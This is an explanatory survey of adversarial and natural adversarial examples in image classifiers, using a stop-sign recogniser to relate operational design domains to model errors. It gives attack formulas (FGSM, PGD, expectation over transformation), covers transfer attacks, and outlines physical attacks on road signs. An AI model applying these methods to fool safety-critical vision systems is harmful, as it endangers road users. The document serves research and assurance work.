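# Adversarial and natural adversarial examples inside a model's specified input domain

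## Input specifications and four ways an input can be inside one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would judge it correctly. The standard case is a photograph with changes too faint to see. A natural adversarial example is an ordinary, unaltered photograph that people classify easily and models misclassify. Engineers and regulators approve a model only for a stated range of inputs, such as clear daylight images of standard road signs. An input can fully meet this specification and still produce a wrong answer. How useful the specification is depends partly on what "inside the range" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

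### Images as arrays, accuracy as an estimate

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as an array of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so its array contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible arrays has more than 360,000 digits.

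A model, usually a neural network, learns from examples how to turn such an array into a label, without anyone writing the rules. Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs match most of the labels. The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a landmark 2012 paper, had 60 million parameters and learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million images.

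Engineers measure a trained model's accuracy on a test set of labelled pictures that they kept out of training. The 2012 network's first choice was wrong on 39.7% of its test images. If the test pictures are a random sample from some source, the error rate on them estimates the error rate over the whole source, and standard statistics gives the margin of error. For example, a model that makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test pictures has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below about 3 in 10,000. This estimate applies only to future pictures from the same source, and it does not show which of them the model will get wrong.

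### Writing down what a model is for

An input specification is a written statement of the inputs that a model's makers intend it to handle. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) illustrates why one is needed with two examples of unusable inputs: a picture taken in complete darkness, given to a person detector, and a cake recipe, given to a chatbot for internet faults.

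For vehicles and aircraft, the specification is usually an operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the standard's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". A note gives examples, such as restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and road features that must be present or absent. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, adopted nearly the same definition in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, but split it into two levels. The aircraft system as a whole has an operational domain, and the component that contains the learned model has an ODD, which refines the system's conditions to the detail needed for data collection. Developers then use the ODD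 to select training data and to monitor inputs in service. EASA has since begun turning this guidance into rules by proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

In practice an ODD is mostly a list of parameters with permitted ranges. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give the example of a function for the take-off phase, with airspeed from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitude from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the airspeed range could be too narrow in service. The list can also allow too much. Kaakai and colleagues use the name "Novelty" only for data that fall within every range on the list but that a better list, with at least one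 more parameter, would exclude.

There is no settled way to write a good list. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA requires an ODD but gives developers no further guidance on defining one. The paper therefore offers a tabular language for doing so. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe that the range of a single parameter can be fairly obvious, but that dependencies between parameters, such as those involving weather, are almost impossible to specify in advance. They treat every ODD as an approximation.

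### Four photographs of a stop sign

Suppose a carmaker builds a stop-sign recogniser. The specification covers 224 by 224 colour frames from the car's front camera, taken in clear daylight without rain, fog or falling snow, and showing a fully visible sign of the standard national pattern at a distance of 5 to 60 metres. The engineers gathered their training photographs in one region between May and September. Four photographs, each of a genuine stop sign, show how the senses of "inside" differ.

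| Photograph | Model's output | Valid format | Declared conditions | In-distribution | Model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight, sign in the headlights | no stop sign | yes | no | no | no |
| Clear noon in January, snow on the ground | no stop sign | yes | yes | no | no |
| June morning, a street from the training region | no stop sign | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same street one second later | stop sign | yes | yes | yes | yes |

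**Format.** All four photographs are arrays of the right size with values in the right range, so the software will process them. A single-channel infrared frame would fail this check, but very little else would. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) uses "input domain" for the set of everything the model can accept. Most of that set is visual static, which the model still labels. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network confidently assigned it to a chosen class. For a standard network on images of 150,528 numbers, the arrays they collected this way for a class varied along more than 130,000 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of one class.

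**Declared conditions.** The midnight photograph is outside the specification in this sense. Daylight, weather and distance are facts about the scene, and a car can check some of them without the image, using a clock, a rain sensor or a map. Deciding where the conditions end takes some judgement. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* counts a fly on the camera lens as part of the operating environment, but puts a cracked lens in a separate category, system failure.

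**Distribution.** An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data. The January photograph meets every declared condition, since no snow is falling, but data collection stopped in September, so the training data contains nothing like it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the same distinction for aviation. It calls inputs "in-ODD" or "in-domain" if they are consistent with a component's defined input space, and "in-distribution" if they are consistent with its functional intent.

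This sense is the hardest to apply to a single image. Engineers have only samples from a distribution over images, and no test settles whether a new image came from that distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this by brightening the test images of a classifier for small pictures. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. They could find no principled point at which the images had left the distribution. Researchers conventionally treat the test set as inside the distribution, but Guérin and colleagues argue that, strictly, only the training images are indisputably inside it.

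**Model scope.** The third photograph is as ordinary as the fourth, and the model gets it wrong. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$D_f = \{x \in X \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of all inputs to the task, and $\Omega$, the "oracle", gives the right answer for each. Below, "model scope" always means $D_f$, the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Retraining the recogniser changes $D_f$, even if the specification and the data stay the same. Nobody can list $D_f$ in advance, because that would require the right answer for every possible image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses scope differently, counting an input as in scope when the network's internal representation contains the features that its output stage relies on, whether or not the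 answer is right.

An engineer can sometimes treat the third photograph as a case of Novelty and repair the specification by adding a parameter. For instance, if the model fails on signs in dappled shade, the carmaker can exclude dappled shade. But if the failures share no property that an engineer can name, the only parameter that would exclude them all is "the model gets it right", which is the same as the model scope.

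### Where adversarial examples belong

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw three of these sets as overlapping regions in the space of all inputs: the ODD, the in-distribution domain and the model scope. The in-distribution domain and the model scope both lie entirely inside the ODD, and they overlap but are not identical. The paper is about run-time monitors, components that reject doubtful inputs or outputs while a system is in use, and it tests the scheme on a runway detector for landing aircraft.

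Problems fall into three kinds, based on these regions. An input outside the ODD, like the midnight sign, is an ODD violation. An input inside the ODD but outside the distribution, like the January sign, is an out-of-distribution threat, which the model may or may not handle correctly. An in-distribution input that still causes a failure, like the first June photograph, is an in-distribution error.

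Dario and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram is tidy partly because of how they chose to draw it. A model can be right about a sign at midnight, but they leave such cases out because a system should never pass that image to the model. They put the distribution inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting data to fit a previously specified ODD, although about 36% of the training images in their own runway data set violated it.

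They give adversarial attacks as an example of a known source of in-distribution errors, but other researchers disagree. In the 2022 paper, Guérin and colleagues followed common practice and used adversarial attacks, along with new object classes and changed lighting, to build *out-of-distribution* test data. The two papers have three authors in common. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* puts adversarial inputs in a separate domain instead of choosing between the two classifications.

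Much of the argument depends on the idea of a data manifold, a thin curved surface, within the space of all arrays, on which realistic images lie. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) measured how far ordinary adversarial examples are from that surface and found that they leave it almost at a right angle. In images of handwritten characters, this happens because certain background pixels never vary in the real data, so an attack that changes them produces an image of zero probability. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar departure in the internal image representations of models that link images with text.

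To test whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses a synthetic task and an attack that, by construction, cannot leave the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that attacks kept approximately on the manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated drawings of curves that either cross themselves or do not. Since they controlled the generator, they could tell whether it could have produced a given altered drawing. It could have produced almost none of the ordinary adversarial examples. When they restricted the attack to drawings the generator could make, the model still classified 94.8% correctly under the most effective setting. They add that "out-of-distribution" describes any individual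 image poorly, and that the question is still debatable for natural photographs, for which nobody has the generator.

On the evidence, most pixel-level attacks probably do leave the distribution, but errors also occur on inputs inside it. The difference matters to whoever builds the monitor, because a detector that looks only at inputs has a chance of catching an image that causes an error only if the image is statistically unusual. It matters less to the author of a specification, because a faintly altered photograph of a standard sign at 30 metres in clear daylight meets the declared conditions whether or not it is in the distribution, unless the specification also rules out tampering.

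### Wrong by whose standard

An output is misclassified if it differs from the oracle $\Omega$, which for photographs is human judgement. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* defines adversarial inputs partly as ones a human would classify correctly. The stop-sign recogniser therefore makes an error when its output differs from what people with normal sight would agree on if they looked at the same frame. If a lorry completely hides the sign, failing to detect it is not an error in this sense, even at a dangerous junction.

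The standard is unclear in borderline cases. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily brightened image of a dog still counts as a dog. Researchers seldom ask people to relabel an image after an attack; they assume the change is too small to have altered the correct answer. Kindermans and Staats could recompute the answer for their curves, which is rarely possible with photographs.

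Regulators also use human performance as a standard, but they apply it to driving overall rather than to single inputs. UN News (2026) reports that a new United Nations regulation requires automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A car could plausibly meet that standard over a year of driving and still miss an occasional stop sign that any attentive driver would notice.

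### The average input and every input

Let $S$ be the set of inputs that satisfy the specification and $P$ the distribution that the test images came from. The carmaker might assert either of two things:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[f(x) = \Omega(x)] \geq 0.99 \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(x) = \Omega(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in S$$

The left-hand statement is an average-case claim. A test set can support it, and it can be true even if the model makes rare errors. The right-hand statement is a worst-case claim, equivalent to saying that $S$ lies entirely within the model scope. A single misclassified photograph in $S$ refutes it, and $S$ is too large for any sample to establish it.

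Official wording often leaves unclear whether a system must work nearly always or without exception inside its domain. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Under guidance from the University of York, developers show that a vehicle will operate safely "within the defined conditions". Results on a test set are evidence only that a system works nearly always.

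The gap between the claims can be very wide. Kindermans and Staats trained a curve classifier on about 66 million drawings, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Accuracy fell to 12.86% when an attack could make changes to each drawing that were very hard to spot. Both figures are correct, but the average-case claim assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, while an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors.

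Most of the research uses a compromise between the two claims. Robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues define it, is the share of test images for which no change within a fixed size limit produces a wrong label. It is a worst-case claim about the inputs near each test image, averaged over the test set. Nobody can try every change, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running several strong attacks and counting the images the model still labels correctly. A stronger attack may cause the model to mislabel some of those images, so the published figure is an upper bound.

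## Perturbations too small for a person to see

Any figure for robust accuracy presupposes a limit on how far an attacker may change an image. Write $x$ for an image whose values run from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ for a perturbation, an array of the same shape that the attacker adds to it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, call $x+\delta$ an adversarial example if

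$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ in advance, and the second condition becomes $f(x+\delta) = t$.

This definition compares two of the model's outputs with each other but not with the right answer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore count an output as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image.

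Most attacks use one of two distances:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The max-norm is the largest change to any single value. A max-norm budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every red, green and blue value at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The Euclidean distance measures the total change across all values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of an image by one step gives a max-norm of about 0.004 and a Euclidean distance of 1.52. With a Euclidean budget of 1.52, the attacker could instead switch two values from 0 to 1, which is a max-norm change of 1. Neither distance measures visibility. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance on both, though few people would notice.

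### The ostrich and the panda

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest Euclidean change $r$ that would give an image a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of values in the image, and the last condition ensures that the result can be displayed as an image. The problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss for the label $l$. This loss falls as the model gives $l$ more probability. They adjusted the weighting until the label changed.

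Szegedy and colleagues' method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. The landmark 2012 network, for example, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds.

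A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of slopes, one for each value in the array. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training already computes such slopes for the model's parameters, and the same procedure yields them for the image. The fast gradient sign method keeps only their signs:

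$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the parameters and $y$ the correct label. The attacker raises each input value by $\varepsilon$ if the loss has a positive slope with respect to it, or lowers it by $\varepsilon$ if the slope is negative. The attacker then clips any value outside the permitted range, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes in the method.

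The best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. A perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the network's label to "gibbon". On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25. People could still read the digits easily, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

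A single step is the best choice only if the slopes stay the same along the way. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the slopes after each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection that enforces the budget. Under the max-norm, if a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, the projection resets it to the nearest permitted value. Despite its name, the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss. Stevinson and colleagues credit the method to work by Madry and colleagues in 2018, and use 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ with five restarts. Four steps in a constant direction would exhaust the budget, so the other 46 serve to correct the direction.

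### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for an altered image is

$$w^\top (x + \delta) = w^\top x + w^\top \delta$$

so the perturbation shifts the score by $w^\top\delta$. Suppose the stop-sign recogniser were such a model, with 150,528 inputs and weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker changes each input by one brightness step, 1/255. If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add:

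$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

The aligned change shifts the score $\sqrt{150{,}528}$ times as much as the random change, or about 388 times. If the recogniser turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, lowering the stop-sign score by 5.9 can cut the probability of a stop sign from 95% to 5%. The random shift moves the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To match the aligned change, random changes would have to be 388 times larger, or about 1.5 per value, which is more than the full range from black to white.

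For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the attacked ones, again with a budget of 0.25.

The aligned shift also depends on the size of the weights. If doubling the number of inputs halved every weight, the shift would stay the same, so high dimension alone does not guarantee the effect. However, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that vulnerability depends on the number of inputs.

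### Straight lines and useful patterns

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave much like linear models. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. When the researchers moved an image steadily in the attack direction, the network's scores changed in visibly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets.

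*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper computed exactly where the boundaries between linear pieces fall along a line between two images. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since the network's output can still rise steadily along a path that crosses many boundaries. But the result does rule out the simple version, in which the network is exactly linear around each image.

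Linearity also does not explain why the damaging direction looks like noise to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the direction contains real information about the label. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

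$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

In the main experiment, researchers build a training set that looks mislabelled. They take a picture of a dog, for example, perturb it slightly until a standard model classifies it as a cat, and label it "cat". They then train a new model on these pictures and test it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new model should do no better than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data.

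In that version, the wrong labels were random, so traces of the visible content could have helped a little. A stricter version gave each class one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. A model that learned from the visible content would then systematically mislabel ordinary photographs. The model trained on this version still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a set of larger photographs, so the perturbations must have contained some information that predicted the true classes.

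This is strong evidence that such features exist, but not that every attack uses them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which no model could learn a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On that view, the model gives far too much weight to part of the right evidence.

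### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores features internally. The output of one layer is a list of numbers $h$, and researchers often treat each feature as a direction $v_i$ in the space of such lists, present with some strength $a_i$. A network that needs more features than it has dimensions must let some directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, reads scores for 1,000 classes from a list of only 512 numbers. If every direction has length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

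$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. For instance, suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the stop-sign direction by 0.1. Raising each by 0.2 adds $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the reading, as much as raising the stop-sign feature itself by 1.

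Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are vulnerable to attack because of superposition, which means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. They used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. When they made each feature rarer in the data, the network packed in more features and became more vulnerable. When they trained it on attacked inputs, it packed in fewer. They could not control superposition in ResNet-18 and could estimate it only indirectly. They found signs that networks trained to resist attacks had less of it, and that an iterative attack activated 2.8 times as many internal features in the last stage as clean images did.

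Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could recompute the right answer after any change. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With fewer dimensions, adversarial examples appeared, and the perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

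Their results on photographs are weaker. They attacked vision transformers, a current type of image network, and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects. For example, a perturbation that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89 when the network represented the ten classes with two numbers, but only 0.16 when it used ten. Attacks also succeeded with ten numbers, so overlap in the final layer cannot be the whole cause. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect.

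The two feature-based explanations may fit together. Elimadi gave the same type of toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which represented non-robust features, in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026). Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, even at settings where ordinary training kept all 100. That would explain why training on attacked inputs reduces superposition, since fewer features need to share the space. However, Elimadi made the strong features 30 times larger than the weak ones, and nobody has shown that non-robust features in photographs are weak in the same way.

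These explanations are compatible with one another and with the geometric account of Salvatore and colleagues, in which each class region fills so much of the space of arrays that every image lies close to it. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence about real photographs. It also points to a problem for the carmaker, because training on more photographs of the same kind would reinforce the model's reliance on the fragile patterns.

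### Attacks that work on other models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between networks that classify handwritten digits. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused a similar network with layers of 100 units to misread 20.3% of the digits. Random noise about 1.5 times as large as the adversarial perturbations caused no errors. Examples made for the smaller network caused the larger one to misread 6.6%.

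Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to models learning similar weights from similar data. They tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, there would be no reason to expect such agreement. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to shared non-robust features. They trained five network designs on a deliberately mislabelled set made with one standard model. The standard model's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set.

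Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlation between inputs in a synthetic task. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. This is the clearest demonstration of a mechanism for transfer, although it comes from very small networks.

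Because of transfer, an attacker does not need the carmaker's model. Someone could train several recognisers on public photographs of stop signs and look for a perturbation that fools them all. Elsayed and colleagues did this with ten image classifiers and tested the results on two others. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, with a fairly large perturbation limit of 32 brightness steps. Combining the answers of several models offers little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a group of twelve digit-recognition networks, and the group was wrong on 91.1% of the altered digits when they designed the attack against the whole group, and on 87.9% when they designed it against only one member.

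### Whether people are affected

If perturbations also changed what people see, it would be less clear that the model had made an error. Elsayed and colleagues tested for this effect in 38 people, using perturbations optimised against the ten classifiers, each fitted with a filter that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask, and the viewer chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, some pictures had the same perturbation flipped upside down, which kept its strength but removed its match with the image.

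People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures. In the cat-and-dog group, 29 of 35 people did worse on them than on clean pictures, and 22 did worse on them than on the flipped controls. At 32 brightness steps, the changes were noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the animal.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used smaller budgets, from 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different wrong class, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. With a budget of 2 steps, they chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, a statistically reliable but very small effect, since guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had played no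 part in making the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time. People made relatively few errors when they simply had to classify one picture, even at 16 steps.

Other researchers doubt that the agreement means much. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images fell to near chance when its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Some of the earlier agreement appeared to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that a model can resist attacks without sorting images as people do.

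People shown a single frame with a small perturbation would still call it a stop sign, even if they show a slight preference when comparing two pictures. If the stop-sign recogniser gives a different answer, it is therefore wrong by the human standard.

### Where the altered photograph belongs

The recogniser handles the clear June photograph correctly, but an attacker can add a perturbation that makes it miss the sign. The altered array has a valid **format** if the attacker clips it to the permitted range and uses whole brightness steps. The panda is a borderline case because, according to Elsayed and colleagues, its perturbation is smaller than one step, so an ordinary 8-bit file cannot store it. An attacker can avoid this problem by allowing a slightly larger perturbation.

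Like any faintly altered photograph, the stop sign image still meets the **declared conditions** unless they rule out tampering. It probably falls outside the **distribution**, partly because an attack activates features in combinations that natural images do not produce, according to Stevinson and colleagues. That is compatible with the findings of Ilyas and colleagues, since each faint pattern may be common in the training data while its combination with a clearly visible stop sign is not. The image is outside the **model scope** by definition.

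These four answers are the same as those for the January photograph with snow on the ground. The carmaker can deal with snow by collecting photographs in winter, but it won't get the perturbed image by taking photographs in any season or place.

This raises the objection that no camera would ever produce such an image, and random variation alone would indeed not produce one. In the linear example, random changes of one step per value shift the score by about 0.015 (one standard deviation), while taking the recogniser from 95% sure to undecided requires a shift of about 2.9, or more than 190 standard deviations. Elsayed and colleagues also accept that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of a real scene.

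But errors very close to a photograph can be a symptom of errors that ordinary camera noise also causes. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier that makes some errors under ordinary noise will also have adversarial examples. Suppose that sensor noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the recogniser misread 1% of noisy copies of a photograph, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. The boundary must then be about $2.3\sigma$ from the original, while a typical noisy copy is $388\sigma$ away. So even with an error rate of only 1%, the nearest error is more than 160 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

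The objection also assumes that every input comes straight from a camera. When a service accepts uploaded files, the sender controls every value in the input. In a car, the attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the model, and anyone with that access could replace the whole frame. Digital perturbations are therefore a fairly minor threat to the carmaker, unless an attacker can put them in front of the lens. Elsayed and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which adversarial examples still worked when photographed, despite the effects of lighting and the camera.

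## Stickers, patches and printed signs

A physical attack changes an object or a scene, rather than the digital image, so that a model makes an error on what its camera records. The attacker doesn't need access to a car's electronics, but can't control the exact pixel values that reach the model, because distance, viewing angle, light, the lens and the printer all alter the pattern.

In the previous section, the perturbation fooled the linear recogniser because every change had the same sign as its weight. If the car moves slightly and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring weight instead. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effects of these changes mostly cancel, and the perturbation does no more than random noise.

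Real networks tolerate small movements better than that, but an early road test was discouraging for attackers. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), researchers attached printed, perturbed stop signs to a real one and drove towards it several times. The camera's distance and angle to each print changed constantly, and the model rarely misread one. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues list further obstacles. A camera may not register a very faint change, printers reproduce colours only approximately, and an attacker can alter a sign but not the changing background behind it.

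### Optimising for many views at once

The standard answer is a method called expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary attack looks for a change that works in one image. This method looks for a change that works on average over the many images a camera might take:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid \tau(x')\big) - \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(\tau(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(\tau(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

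Here $x$ is the object's original appearance, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the wrong label the attacker wants. Each transformation $\tau$ turns the object's appearance into one possible camera image, for example a rotated, darker or more distant one, and $T$ is the probability distribution from which the attacker draws these transformations. The first term rises as the model gives the wrong label more probability. The second term penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space where equal distances look roughly equally different to people. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

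Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so at each gradient step the attacker averages the gradients over a new batch of random views. For a solid object, $x$ is the colouring of the surface and $\tau$ includes rendering the object from some viewpoint. Each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradients are easy to calculate.

Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial example generally needs a larger, more visible alteration to work across a wider range of transformations, such as changes in viewpoint.

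The researchers first tested the method on 1,000 photographs, altering each to make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label. They tested every altered photograph under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise, and on average the model gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time. They then made an altered turtle and an altered baseball with a colour 3D printer and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The model classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else wrong in 16, and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59, as something else wrong in 31, and as a baseball in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The turtle showed that a physical object could cause errors from many viewpoints, not just in a single photograph.

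### Stickers and patches

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same kind of averaging to full-size road signs, aiming to make a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". Since simulated views can miss physical effects, they also used photographs of real signs at different distances and angles. They confined the changes to areas shaped like graffiti, reasoning that people expect vandalism and ignore it, and added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

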